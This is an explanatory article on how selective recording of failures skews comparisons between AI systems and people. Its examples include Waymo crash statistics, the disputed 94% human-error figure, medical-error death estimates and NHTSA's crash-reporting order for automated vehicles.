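# How failures are recorded when AI is compared with people, and what that does to the case for automation

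## How a claim that AI outperforms people is put together

A claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms people compares how often each fails at the same work. Taxi operators and carmakers make such claims about crashes, medical researchers about missed diagnoses, and developers of risk scores and chatbots about the judgements of courts and professionals. The two failure rates seldom come from the same kind of record. A company's sensors may log every scrape that a driverless car suffers, while a motorist's scrape against a bollard may never be recorded. Selective documentation, the unequal recording of failures on the two sides of a comparison, can make the machine look better or worse than it is, and the error can be larger than the real difference.

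Companies cite claims that AI outperforms people to lawmakers whose approval they need. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, told the US Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 that its system had "10x fewer serious injury or worse crashes" than human drivers. The industry group NetChoice offers Waymo's figures to the public and says "anyone can check them". Employers use such claims to argue for replacing staff. Mitchell Katz, who heads New York City's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if regulators allowed it. Radiologists called the remark dangerous and naive, according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. The evidence for such claims is often thin. In medicine, they often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding, according to *Ethical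 guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024).

### The four counts

Waymo says on its safety page that a comparison of crash rates "boils down to 4 simple counts", and the same holds in other fields. The counts are the machine's failures, the machine's exposure, people's failures and people's exposure. Exposure is the amount of activity in which failures could occur, such as miles driven, patients assessed or cases decided. Failures divided by exposure give a rate, and the machine's rate divided by the human rate gives a rate ratio. A ratio below 1 means the machine had the lower failure rate.

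The two exposures can differ enormously. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with 222 billion driven by people in the same places and years, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research body that published the study. The imbalance is less of a problem than it may seem, because nearly all the statistical uncertainty comes from the smaller side. Waymo shows this by holding its own total at 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles and varying the number of human miles. Beyond about 100 million human miles, the margin of error hardly changes. If a count misses failures, however, more miles only narrow the margin of error around the wrong number.

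Often one of the exposures is missing. US regulators have collected reports of automated-vehicle crashes since 2021, but not mileage. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo volunteers its mileage while other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate a meaningful crash rate for those companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoided the problem by studying what kinds of crash automated cars have when they do crash. This approach needs no mileage and covers every operator, but it does not show whether the cars crash more or less often than people do.

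A comparison can also mislead if its two crash rates use different units. In 2022 American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes, involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. An operator of self-driving vehicles counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. An analyst who takes 1.9 from a summary table instead, an easy mistake according to Waymo, will make the self-driving vehicles look nearly twice as bad relative to human drivers as they are.

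### The choices behind the counts

Anyone comparing AI with people has to decide what counts as a failure, and a definition that seems objective can mislead. For example, a tow is a less reliable sign of a serious crash for an automated car than for a human-driven one. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such studies, explains that a human-driven car usually needs a tow because damage has stopped it from running, whereas an automated car may need one because a light knock has disabled a sensor. In the federal crash reports, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, even though the automated vehicle was disproportionately the one standing still when the other hit it. When Jang counted any crash with a tow as serious, reversing crashes made up 10.3 times as large a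 share of the automated vehicles' serious crashes as of the human drivers'. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

The human baseline is the measured human performance against which an AI system is compared, and the comparator is the group of people, in particular conditions, whose performance is measured. Waymo uses all drivers in the areas where it operates, including drunk and distracted ones, because it wants to know how its cars change the status quo. That is a reasonable aim, but a sober and careful driver can't use the comparison to decide whether to give up the wheel. Waymo has modelled an attentive, unimpaired driver in other research. Calculating a crash rate for such drivers would require knowing how many miles people drive in that state, and nobody has a good figure, so the choice of comparator depends partly on the available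 data.

For tests of general ability, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, response format and tools as the machine. In practice, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) observes, researchers tend to use people who are "easy to get", such as graduate students and collaborators. On academic tasks, such a sample probably sets a higher bar than the general population would. In medicine, by contrast, VPH Institute's *The trouble with AI beats doctors stories* describes some comparisons that included non-experts in the human group, which made the AI look superior.

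The human and AI data should also cover the same period and conditions, as far as the data permit. Waymo limits its human benchmark to the counties and road types where its cars drive, and gives more weight to the districts they visit most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage is available only as an annual average. Teoh and colleagues faced a smaller mismatch in timing, because their automated-vehicle reports began in July 2021 while the human mileage covered that whole year. Their overall result held with or without the 2021 data.

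### How unequal recording changes the result

Suppose that all these choices are sound. The comparison can still mislead, because each count contains only the failures that somebody recorded. Detection probability is the chance that a failure which happened enters the record used for the comparison. If the machine's true failure rate is A and its detection probability is a, its recorded rate is a × A. With H and h for the human side, the recorded human rate is h × H. Dividing one by the other gives:

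recorded rate ratio = true rate ratio × (AI detection probability ÷ human detection probability)

Two invented cases show the formula at work in opposite directions.

| Case | Side | True failures | Share recorded | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a), per million miles | AI | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| | Humans | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| (b), per thousand cases | AI | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| | Humans | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |

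In case (a), the machine is better than the humans, with a true ratio of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Its failures are 2.5 times as likely to be recorded as the humans' failures, so the recorded ratio is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, and the machine looks twice as bad as the humans. In case (b), the machine is worse, with a true ratio of 1.2. Its failures are only a fifth as likely to be recorded, so the recorded ratio is 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the machine looks 76% better than the humans.

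Missing failures bias the ratio only if one record misses a larger share of them than the other. If both records miss half of all failures, the recorded ratio is still correct, though it rests on fewer events. Under the formula, a recorded advantage of 10% disappears if the machine's failures are 90% as likely to be recorded as human ones. Explaining away a recorded tenfold advantage would require human failures to be ten times as likely to be recorded, which is much harder to believe without evidence.

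Jang applies this reasoning to another kind of omission. A language model had sorted the crash reports into types, and the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang could not measure the model's accuracy on that type directly. But to explain the whole gap, the model would have had to miss more than half of all such crashes, assuming it never put other crashes into that category by mistake.

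Detection usually takes several steps, and the losses compound. *Finding the True Number of Females with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* sets out the algebra for a medical case. Somebody must recognise possible autism in a girl before a clinician can diagnose it, so the shares that get through each stage have to be multiplied. Likewise, somebody must notice a failure by a machine or a person, report it, and file it under the right heading. If each step catches 80% of what reaches it, only about 51% of failures are recorded.

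A single detection probability also averages over very different kinds of failure. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) ranks medical outcomes by how easily unequal attention distorts them, from death from any cause (least) to complaints such as headache or anxiety (most). Its example is a hypothetical trial of blood thinners in people who have survived a major stroke. A second major stroke is hard to miss in either group, but patients on the drug see their doctors more often and may therefore report more headaches. For the same reason, selective documentation is less likely to distort a comparison of deaths or serious injuries than a comparison of dents, although serious events are rare, so the margin of error is wide.

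The formula assumes that every recorded failure really was one, which is not always true. Of 977 separate incidents that companies reported for highly automated vehicles, Teoh and colleagues judged that 76 were not crashes. In some of these, a car ran over small debris or a parking gate came down on it.

A better survey or sensor might have caught a failure that happened but went unrecorded. But when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

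### Where the imbalance comes from

Some of the difference in recorded failures comes from reporting rules. American drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if it causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many fail to report even then. The federal order for automated vehicles, the Standing General Order, at first covered any physical contact. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 of the resulting crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and company branding. The answer was yes or maybe for only 22%. An analyst who compared all 736 with police-reported human crashes would have counted between four and five times as many automated-vehicle crashes as a like-for-like comparison would, a larger distortion than the one in case (a).

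The regulator collected the reports mainly to find defects and order recalls, and a low reporting threshold makes sense for that purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the mistake comes later, when analysts treat monitoring data as though it had been designed for comparison. Such data may be unsuitable for ranking a machine against people even if it accurately records the events it was meant to capture.

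Instruments add to the imbalance even where the rules are the same. An automated car's sensors register contacts too slight for many drivers to notice or remember. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo has reported to the regulator, each vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour, and the company concedes that there is no reliable comparable figure for human drivers. A similar problem has arisen in hospitals without AI. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality* (2013) explains that hospitals that scan more of their surgical patients for blood clots find more clots and so score worse on a published measure of quality. The imbalance can also favour the machine. If colleagues routinely check a clinician's readings but nobody checks the software's, the result will resemble case (b).

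Rules and instruments can cause failures to be detected unequally without anyone acting in bad faith. In medicine, Núñez and Matthews write, unequal detection more often results from expected and appropriate behaviour by patients and doctors who know which treatment is in use.

A company that wants a good result can deliberately define failure narrowly, publish results only from a favourable period, or pick a weak comparator. Goodall (2021), in *A Methodology for Normalizing Safety Statistics of Partially Automated Vehicles*, found that manufacturers generally reported crash rates with proprietary metrics, which made comparison with ordinary drivers difficult. However, control over the definitions does not prove abuse. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often holds the only complete logs and exposure figures, so excluding operators would make many serious evaluations impossible.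 They ask instead for open definitions and independent replication.

It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether an account is slanted or just short. Operators write the narrative part of each federal crash report themselves and also fill in a set of standard fields. Jang compared the two and found that the narrative didn't mention the airbag in at least 20 of the 112 crashes where one had deployed, or the police in at least 237 of the 512 where the fields named a police agency. The companies had disclosed these facts elsewhere on the same form, but a researcher who read only the narratives would have rated those crashes as too minor to report. The wording also affected the language model. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model, working from the operators' accounts, classified only 7 of them that way. Jang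 used the standard fields for that part of the analysis.

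## What records of human error contain and leave out

No company logs everything that human drivers, doctors and pilots get wrong, so researchers assemble the record from police forms, insurance claims, telephone interviews, hospital notes and accident inquiries. This record understates human error in some places and overstates it in others. Most crashes never get into police files, so those files make human drivers look better than they are. The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes exaggerates drivers' responsibility, because the crashes attributed to them alone often had other causes too.

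### Crashes missing from police files

*The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual estimate of how many American crashes go unreported. It was written for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. By its estimate, Americans had 14.2 million crashes in 2019, and police files held fewer than half of them. The files lacked 59.7% of the crashes that damaged only property and 31.9% of those that injured somebody. The estimated share of people missing from the files falls as injuries get worse, from about 34% of those with minor injuries to 27% for moderate injuries, 6% for serious ones, and zero for still graver injuries and deaths.

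Waymo cites this study on its safety page, but gives the share of property-damage crashes missing from police records as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The study's figure is 59.7%, so 69.7% is probably a typo. To correct for unreported crashes, an analyst divides the police count by the share of crashes that police recorded. This multiplies the count by about 2.5 if 59.7% are missing, but by 3.3 if 69.7% are, which would make human drivers' estimated crash rate a third higher.

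The estimate starts from a household survey in late 2009 and early 2010, in which interviewers spoke to people who had been in a crash during the previous 12 months. According to NHTSA, 697 of the 2,299 crashes in the survey were not reported to the police, or about 30% after weighting. A similar survey in 1981 found 47%.

For property damage, Blincoe and colleagues used insurance data as well as the survey. In the survey interviews, 36% of the damaged vehicles whose occupants were uninjured had not been reported to police. But insurers had received far more claims than either the interviews or the police data implied, and the researchers trusted the insurers' records more than the interviews. Their final count for 2019 was 7.8 million vehicles in police reports of property-damage crashes and 11.5 million, or 60% of the total, that were not in police reports. The insurance data therefore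 account for much of the difference between 36% and 60%.

The estimate that 32% of injuries go unreported depends on a different adjustment. Interviewers had asked in detail only about the respondent's own injuries, and the study's 2015 edition left out anyone else hurt in the same vehicle. For the 2023 edition, Blincoe and colleagues went back to two questions about other injured occupants and multiplied the number of unreported injuries by 1.51, assuming that those occupants' injuries were about as severe as the respondents' own. Without this adjustment, the estimate would be about 24%.

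Nobody has put a margin of error on the 32%. Waymo, which uses it to raise its human benchmark for injury crashes, says that a confidence interval is hard to calculate because the figure combines several sources, and acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. The damage threshold for a police report is $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania goes by whether a vehicle needed a tow. Even when a driver calls the police, officers may decide that the damage is too slight for a report. A national average could therefore be quite wrong for Phoenix or San Francisco. The figure also relies on interviews from more than 16 years ago, for a survey NHTSA commissioned because it worried that mobile phones and changes in insurance had made earlier estimates obsolete.

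Police also misjudge injuries in the crashes they do record. Officers without medical training assess injuries at the roadside, sometimes after the ambulance has left. Blincoe and colleagues report a comparison of police codes with medically based ratings for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, using data from the 1980s. About 26% of the people police had marked as uninjured were hurt, and 32% of those marked as incapacitated had only a minor injury. An analyst who corrects only for missing reports leaves both kinds of error in place.

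### Where the 94% came from

The 94% figure comes from NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page statistical note. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes, each involving at least one car or other light vehicle damaged enough to need a tow. They recorded what the vehicle was doing beforehand, the event that made the crash imminent, the immediate reason for that event (which NHTSA called the "critical reason"), and any other factors that made a crash more likely. Investigators normally assigned only one critical reason per crash, and in 94% of crashes they assigned it to a driver. They assigned about 2% each to vehicles, the environment and unknown reasons.

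Suppose a driver takes a badly marked bend too fast on worn tyres. NHTSA classes "too fast for the curve" as a decision error, so investigators may well assign the critical reason to the driver. They then record the markings and the tyres as associated factors, which the 94% figure does not count. NHTSA explained in the note that the critical reason is often the last failure in a causal chain and is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". It added that investigators had not meant to blame the drivers.

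Investigators arrived at the 2% for vehicles by looking at them only from the outside. They could see a bald tyre but would have missed many internal faults, so NHTSA cautioned that the vehicle figures might not be representative. The warnings had little effect. A resident who saw no value in vehicle safety inspections wrote to Maine's legislature that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%.

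NHTSA ignored its own warning too. Its web page on automated vehicles told readers that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error" and said the vehicles' potential to save lives was rooted in this fact, according to Vice's *Famous statistic blaming car crashes on human error is wrong*. In July 2017, Jack Danielson of NHTSA told a congressional committee that human choice and error were behind more than 90% of serious crashes, as Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) recounts. State officials also repeated the number, and Iowa's director of traffic and safety defended it as a way to generalise about causes without judging individual crashes.

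Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called the statistic "dangerous" in January 2022. Safety groups had already written to the transport secretary to object, and critics called the figure an excuse for rising crashes, according to an Associated Press story in Sentinel Colorado. They worried that officials who blamed drivers for nearly every crash would neglect road design and vehicle safety. NHTSA removed the number from its materials a few days after Homendy's remarks, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022). The NTSB may also tend to attribute accidents to people. Visual Expert, an expert witness's website, cites a 2009 study of 27 NTSB investigations in which the agency attributed the cause to a person in 26.

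The 94% figure also cannot show how many crashes automation would prevent. A driver is nearly always the last party able to prevent a crash, so a method that looks for the last failure will nearly always identify the driver. If all cars were driverless, investigators using the same method would presumably assign most critical reasons to software. A machine that never loses attention might prevent many of the recognition errors, which made up 41% of driver errors, but it could make perception errors of its own.

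### Deaths from medical error

In medicine, no national register counts the deaths that errors cause. American mortality statistics come from death certificates, which are designed to record diseases and injuries. Makary and Daniel (2016), in *Medical error*, argued that this leaves error out of the official list of leading causes of death. They calculated an average rate of death from error using earlier studies of hospital patients, then applied it to all US hospital admissions in 2013. This gave an estimate of 251,454 deaths a year, which would make medical error the third most common cause of death.

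Very few observed deaths support that number. According to KevinMD's *Medical error is not the third leading cause of death* (2020), a post on a physicians' blog, it comes from three outdated studies with 35 deaths between them. *No, medical errors aren’t 3rd top cause of US deaths* checks those counts against the original papers and finds discrepancies that account for six of the 35. The estimate uses nine deaths where one paper reported eight, and 14 where another reported nine. The paper that reported nine deaths also counted harms that "caused or contributed to" a death. When a very sick patient dies after a mistake, it can be hard to tell whether the patient would otherwise have lived, and a tally that includes contributing errors will overstate the deaths that better care would have prevented.

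An older estimate, from the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human*, used the same kind of extrapolation. The report, published around the turn of the century, scaled up one study from New York and another from Colorado and Utah to the whole country, according to McGill University. It estimated between 44,000 and 98,000 deaths a year.

Reviews that start from deaths give even lower estimates. A British study classed only 3.6% of deaths in hospital as potentially avoidable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical error* (2016), a commentary on a US government patient safety site. American hospitals may differ from British ones, but not by enough to make the highest estimate, 251,454 avoidable deaths a year, plausible. At the British rate, that estimate would imply about seven million American hospital deaths a year, more than twice the number of Americans who die of all causes.

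Makary and Daniel thought their figure was too low because the studies they used covered only deaths in hospital and could find only errors that appeared in health records. Such studies do miss errors, since a doctor who overlooks a tumour may leave no trace of the mistake in the notes, and the patient may die at home years later. These gaps are a reason to doubt every estimate, but they don't support Makary and Daniel's particular number.

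The spread in these totals is a reason not to use any of them as a human baseline for comparisons with AI. The highest is nearly six times the lowest figure in *To Err Is Human*. The totals also mix wrong diagnoses with surgical mistakes, drug mix-ups and hospital infections, most of which a system that reads scans could not prevent. Comparing the totals with reports of harm from medical AI would mean comparing national extrapolations with individual complaints.

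### Blame for the person nearest the machine

Some failures are recorded as human error even though a machine had a large part in them. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a highly automated system fails, the public and sometimes the official inquiry tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish applies it to the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

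One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the aircraft's computers handed control to the pilots and withdrew the protection that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Recovering required pushing the nose down, but one pilot pushed while another pulled, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle of the wings to the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

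French investigators named a combination of causes, including the aircraft's feedback to the crew, training, communication and the pilots' responses. American news outlets focused on the pilots. Further down, a typical report mentioned that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, but not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot meets its standard if it works as specified and gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the autopilot has not malfunctioned under the rules, so the failure is attributed to the pilot and then counts as evidence for more automation.

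The argument has limits. The crew of Flight 447 did make the inputs that crashed a recoverable aircraft, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often people are blamed for machines' failures. Elish also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses and investigators and newspapers blamed the software, though only after months of inquiry. The record of human error therefore cannot be corrected by a fixed percentage. Where a person and an automated system share control, an analyst has to read the individual cases before counting a failure against either.

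### Accidents that people prevent

Accident records also leave out what people do well. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) examined this gap for NASA in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. They report that analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents, and that planners have used this figure to justify reducing or eliminating the role of people. Uber, for example, argued in its plans for air taxis that operators should aim for full autonomy as quickly as possible because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths.

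Equipment malfunctions require the crew to step in on 20% of flights, according to a working group of the US aviation regulator (the FAA) and the industry, cited by Holbrook and colleagues. The crew usually recovers without difficulty, and the flight does not appear in an accident database. Airlines have systems for reporting what goes wrong, but pilots and air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that adapting to routine disturbances was simply part of the job. Trained observers on some ordinary flights also record good responses, but in unstructured written comments that are hard to analyse.

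*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by members of the same NASA project in the magazine of the pilots' union ALPA, estimates the size of the imbalance. Between 2007 and 2016, there were about 629,000 successful jet flights worldwide for every accident. If crews stepped in on 20% of flights, there were about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error also contributed to 80% of accidents, there were about 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error.

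The researchers call this a thought exercise, and it should count only as that. Not every intervention prevents an accident, since many malfunctions would have done no harm if the crew had ignored them, and automation could have handled others. The union, which is campaigning against smaller crews, also has an interest in a large number. But interventions outnumber accidents by enough to matter. On these figures, if even one intervention in 157,000 prevented an accident, pilots would prevent as many accidents as they contribute to. If one in 1,000 did, they would prevent about 157 accidents for each one they contribute to.

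Nobody knows how often pilots prevent accidents. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* acknowledges that there is "little or no quantitative data" on accidents averted by crews, and describes an attempt by NASA and the FAA to measure the pilot's contribution in a Boeing 737 simulator. Without such data, a tally of errors is not enough to predict what would happen if a machine replaced pilots. The tally covers only the accidents that pilots cause, which would end. It leaves out the accidents that pilots now prevent, which would happen unless the machine prevented them too, and any new accidents the machine might cause.

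Even telling a success from an error can be difficult. Holbrook and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports, in which only 12.4% fully kept to the published height and path for their arrival. The flight data alone did not show why the others deviated, so a strict auditor could count them all as lapses, even though some crews may have left the path to avoid a storm.

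This gap distorts comparisons of crashes per mile much less. A driver who brakes in time adds no crash to the human count, so the human crash rate already reflects that success. Unrecorded successes are misleading mainly when someone argues from the share of accidents that involve human error, or proposes to remove a person who currently steps in when automation fails.

### The harm that human error still does

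Someone can criticize the 94% figure and still think people drive dangerously. Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 14,219 people died in 2019 in crashes involving alcohol. They attributed 11,921 of those deaths, or 33% of all road deaths that year, to alcohol itself, since a driver who has been drinking can also have a crash that would have happened anyway. Crashes involving speeding killed 10,192 people, and crashes involving a distracted driver killed 10,546. These groups overlap, so their totals can't be added together, and only the 11,921 figure is an estimate of deaths caused by the behavior rather than deaths in crashes that involved it. Alcohol and speeding were still among the contributors to road deaths in 2024, when 39,254 people died, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*.

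There is also good evidence of preventable harm in medicine that does not depend on the disputed death estimates. According to KevinMD, British researchers pooled 70 studies covering 337,025 patients, most of them in general hospitals. Of these patients, 47,148 suffered harm, and reviewers judged 25,977 of those cases preventable, nearly 8% of all the patients. Preventable harm can come from bad equipment or understaffing as well as from an individual's mistake, but a rate that high leaves plenty of room for improvement.

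Elish criticizes how blame falls on pilots but accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer. On the roads, a computer cannot be drunk, so the deaths that Blincoe and colleagues attribute to alcohol are a better guide to the possible gain than the 94% figure. But driverless cars can prevent those deaths only if they replace trips that people would have driven drunk and do not cause other fatal crashes in their place.

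## What companies must report when an automated car fails

Since 2021, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required named companies to report crashes of cars that were driving themselves or steering under a person's supervision. Before this requirement, called the Standing General Order, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news stories, police referrals and companies that volunteered the information, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The order brings in many minor crashes that would be missing from police records, which leave out most of the dents that human drivers cause. But companies don't have to report their mileage or failures in which nothing gets hit.

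### Who must report, and when

In May 2026 the order applied to 106 carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Private owners do not have to report anything. Under the version now in force, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

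The order defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, any damage, injury or death. The definition covers an automated car even if it hits nothing, as long as its steering or braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. For example, if the car brakes abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a parked van, the company may have to report the crash.

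The driving system must have been on at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. A driver who sees trouble coming may grab the wheel two seconds before a collision, and an analyst who checked only the moment of impact would attribute the crash to the person. (Tesla counts back only five seconds in its own safety figures, according to a letter to the regulator from Senator Markey's office (2026).)

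A company must report a serious crash within five days of hearing about it, and a lesser one by the 15th of the month after it hears. This applies whether it learns of the crash from the car's own data, a customer, a newspaper, a lawsuit or any other source. It must report an allegation even if it has not checked it. A crash can count as serious because of what happened to the other party, for instance if an airbag opened only in the other car.

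Reporting rules are stricter for automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, than for supervised driving systems. The stricter rules apply even if a safety operator is on board. The table shows which crashes companies had to report before and after an amendment took effect on June 16, 2025.

| Crash | Automated system, before | Automated system, since | Supervised system, before | Supervised system, since |
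|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None of these, but a vehicle needed a tow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less; the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Yes | Yes | No | No |
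| Only property damage, $1,000 or less; another vehicle hit the automated car | Yes | No | No | No |

Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving systems that a driver must supervise. Those totals cannot show which kind of system is safer, because carmakers have installed supervised systems in millions of vehicles and don't have to report most of the minor crashes that a driverless taxi company must.

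### What changed in June 2025

Before the amendment, companies had to report every crash of a car with an automated driving system, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). Now they normally don't have to report a crash that causes only property damage of $1,000 or less. They must still report it if their car was the only vehicle involved, or if their car struck another vehicle or an object, such as a bollard. If another driver bumps an automated taxi at a red light and causes only minor damage, the crash is therefore usually left out of the data.

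NHTSA wrote that it had designed the amendment's reporting limits to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. After reviewing thousands of reports, it had concluded that minor fender benders rarely gave it anything to act on. The amendment also extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five and ended most duplicate reporting, in which a software developer and a fleet operator might both report the same crash.

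The change means that crash counts from before and after June 2025 can't be compared. Suppose an operator had 100 crashes in the first half of 2025. In 40 of them another vehicle lightly hit its car, and in 30 its own car did the hitting. If the same crashes happened in the second half, the operator would report only the other 60. Its crash count would fall by 40%, and the share of reported crashes in which its own car did the hitting would rise from 30% to 50%, even though its cars drove no differently.

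The real drop is probably smaller than some critics of the change might fear, since NHTSA says most crashes reportable under the old rules remain reportable, but it will vary by operator. A fleet that drives mostly in dense traffic, where other drivers bump into it, will stop reporting a larger share of its crashes than a fleet on open roads. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting only outcomes that companies had to report under both the old and new rules, such as airbag deployments, or by judging each report individually, as the insurance institute's researchers did.

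The new threshold resembles the usual one for drivers' reports to the police, but companies must still report low-cost scrapes that their own cars cause, while human drivers need not. Comparing the raw reports with police-reported human crashes therefore still makes automated cars look worse than they are, though by less than before.

For supervised systems, the amendment removed the requirement to report crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow but nobody went to hospital, no airbag opened and no vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports criticised this change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025). It was relieved that the government had kept the order, because advisers to the incoming administration had reportedly recommended scrapping it. But it thought the agency should have tackled underreporting by companies instead of reducing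 what they had to report.

### Why the order does not produce crash rates

Companies do not have to report their mileage or the size of their fleets. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that one company could report more crashes than another because it operates more vehicles over many more miles. In its paperwork estimates, NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, more than five times the pace of late 2025. If the number rises that far, the reports alone will also not show whether the cars got worse or the fleets got bigger.

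NHTSA had a chance to add mileage to the reports in 2026. It needed approval from the White House budget office (OMB) to keep collecting them for another three years, so it had to invite public comment. Most of the 14 comments supported the order but asked for changes. In May, NHTSA replied that it would keep the order as it was. It wrote that the order gives early warning of defects and is not "currently a program designed to support normalized, 'apples-to-apples' comparison scorecards". It said that adding total mileage would change the order's focus and its burden on companies, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company.

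Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal rejected that answer in their June letter. Senator Markey's office argued that companies were promoting their cars with safety statistics that the regulator lacked the data to check. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to report mileage, fleet size, road type and the methods behind any public safety claim.

NHTSA is right that it can find defects without crash rates. Between June 2025 and July 2026, its follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Its argument that reporting mileage would burden companies is weaker for driverless fleets, because an operator knows how far its taxis have driven, and Waymo already publishes the figure. A carmaker may find it harder to learn how far private owners have driven with a supervised system on, especially in older cars that send back little data.

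The reporting duty lasts until April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the amended order. The agency intends to make the duty permanent through a regulation. At the end of July 2026 it was still developing the proposed rule. The public will be able to comment on the proposal, so the question of mileage may come up again.

### Failures in which nothing gets hit

An automated car can fail badly without hitting anyone. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its motorway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Under the order, companies don't have to report such failures unless they end in an impact. They also don't have to report a near miss with a child, or an injury to a passenger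 when the car brakes hard and hits nothing.

Driverless cars have also blocked emergency crews. The senators' letter cites an April 2026 news report in which officials said five Waymo cars had blocked first responders during a shooting. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the transport department told developers in July to fix the problem, and said that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders" endangers the public. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg in an article republished by Claims Journal that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to drive the vehicle away. A human driver can usually respond to a shout or a wave, so driverless cars may be especially prone to this failure, which crash rates leave out.

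NHTSA learns about such events from complaints, news coverage and its own investigations, and the Waymo recall shows that a company may act without a crash report. But the agency has no count of these events. In May 2026 it declined to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to the burden on companies. A near miss is also much harder to define than a collision.

A full count of driverless cars' lapses would still not allow a comparison with people, because nobody records how often per mile human drivers make the same mistakes, such as passing stopped school buses or blocking ambulances. Even if driverless cars crash less, that does not show whether they drive better than people around school buses.

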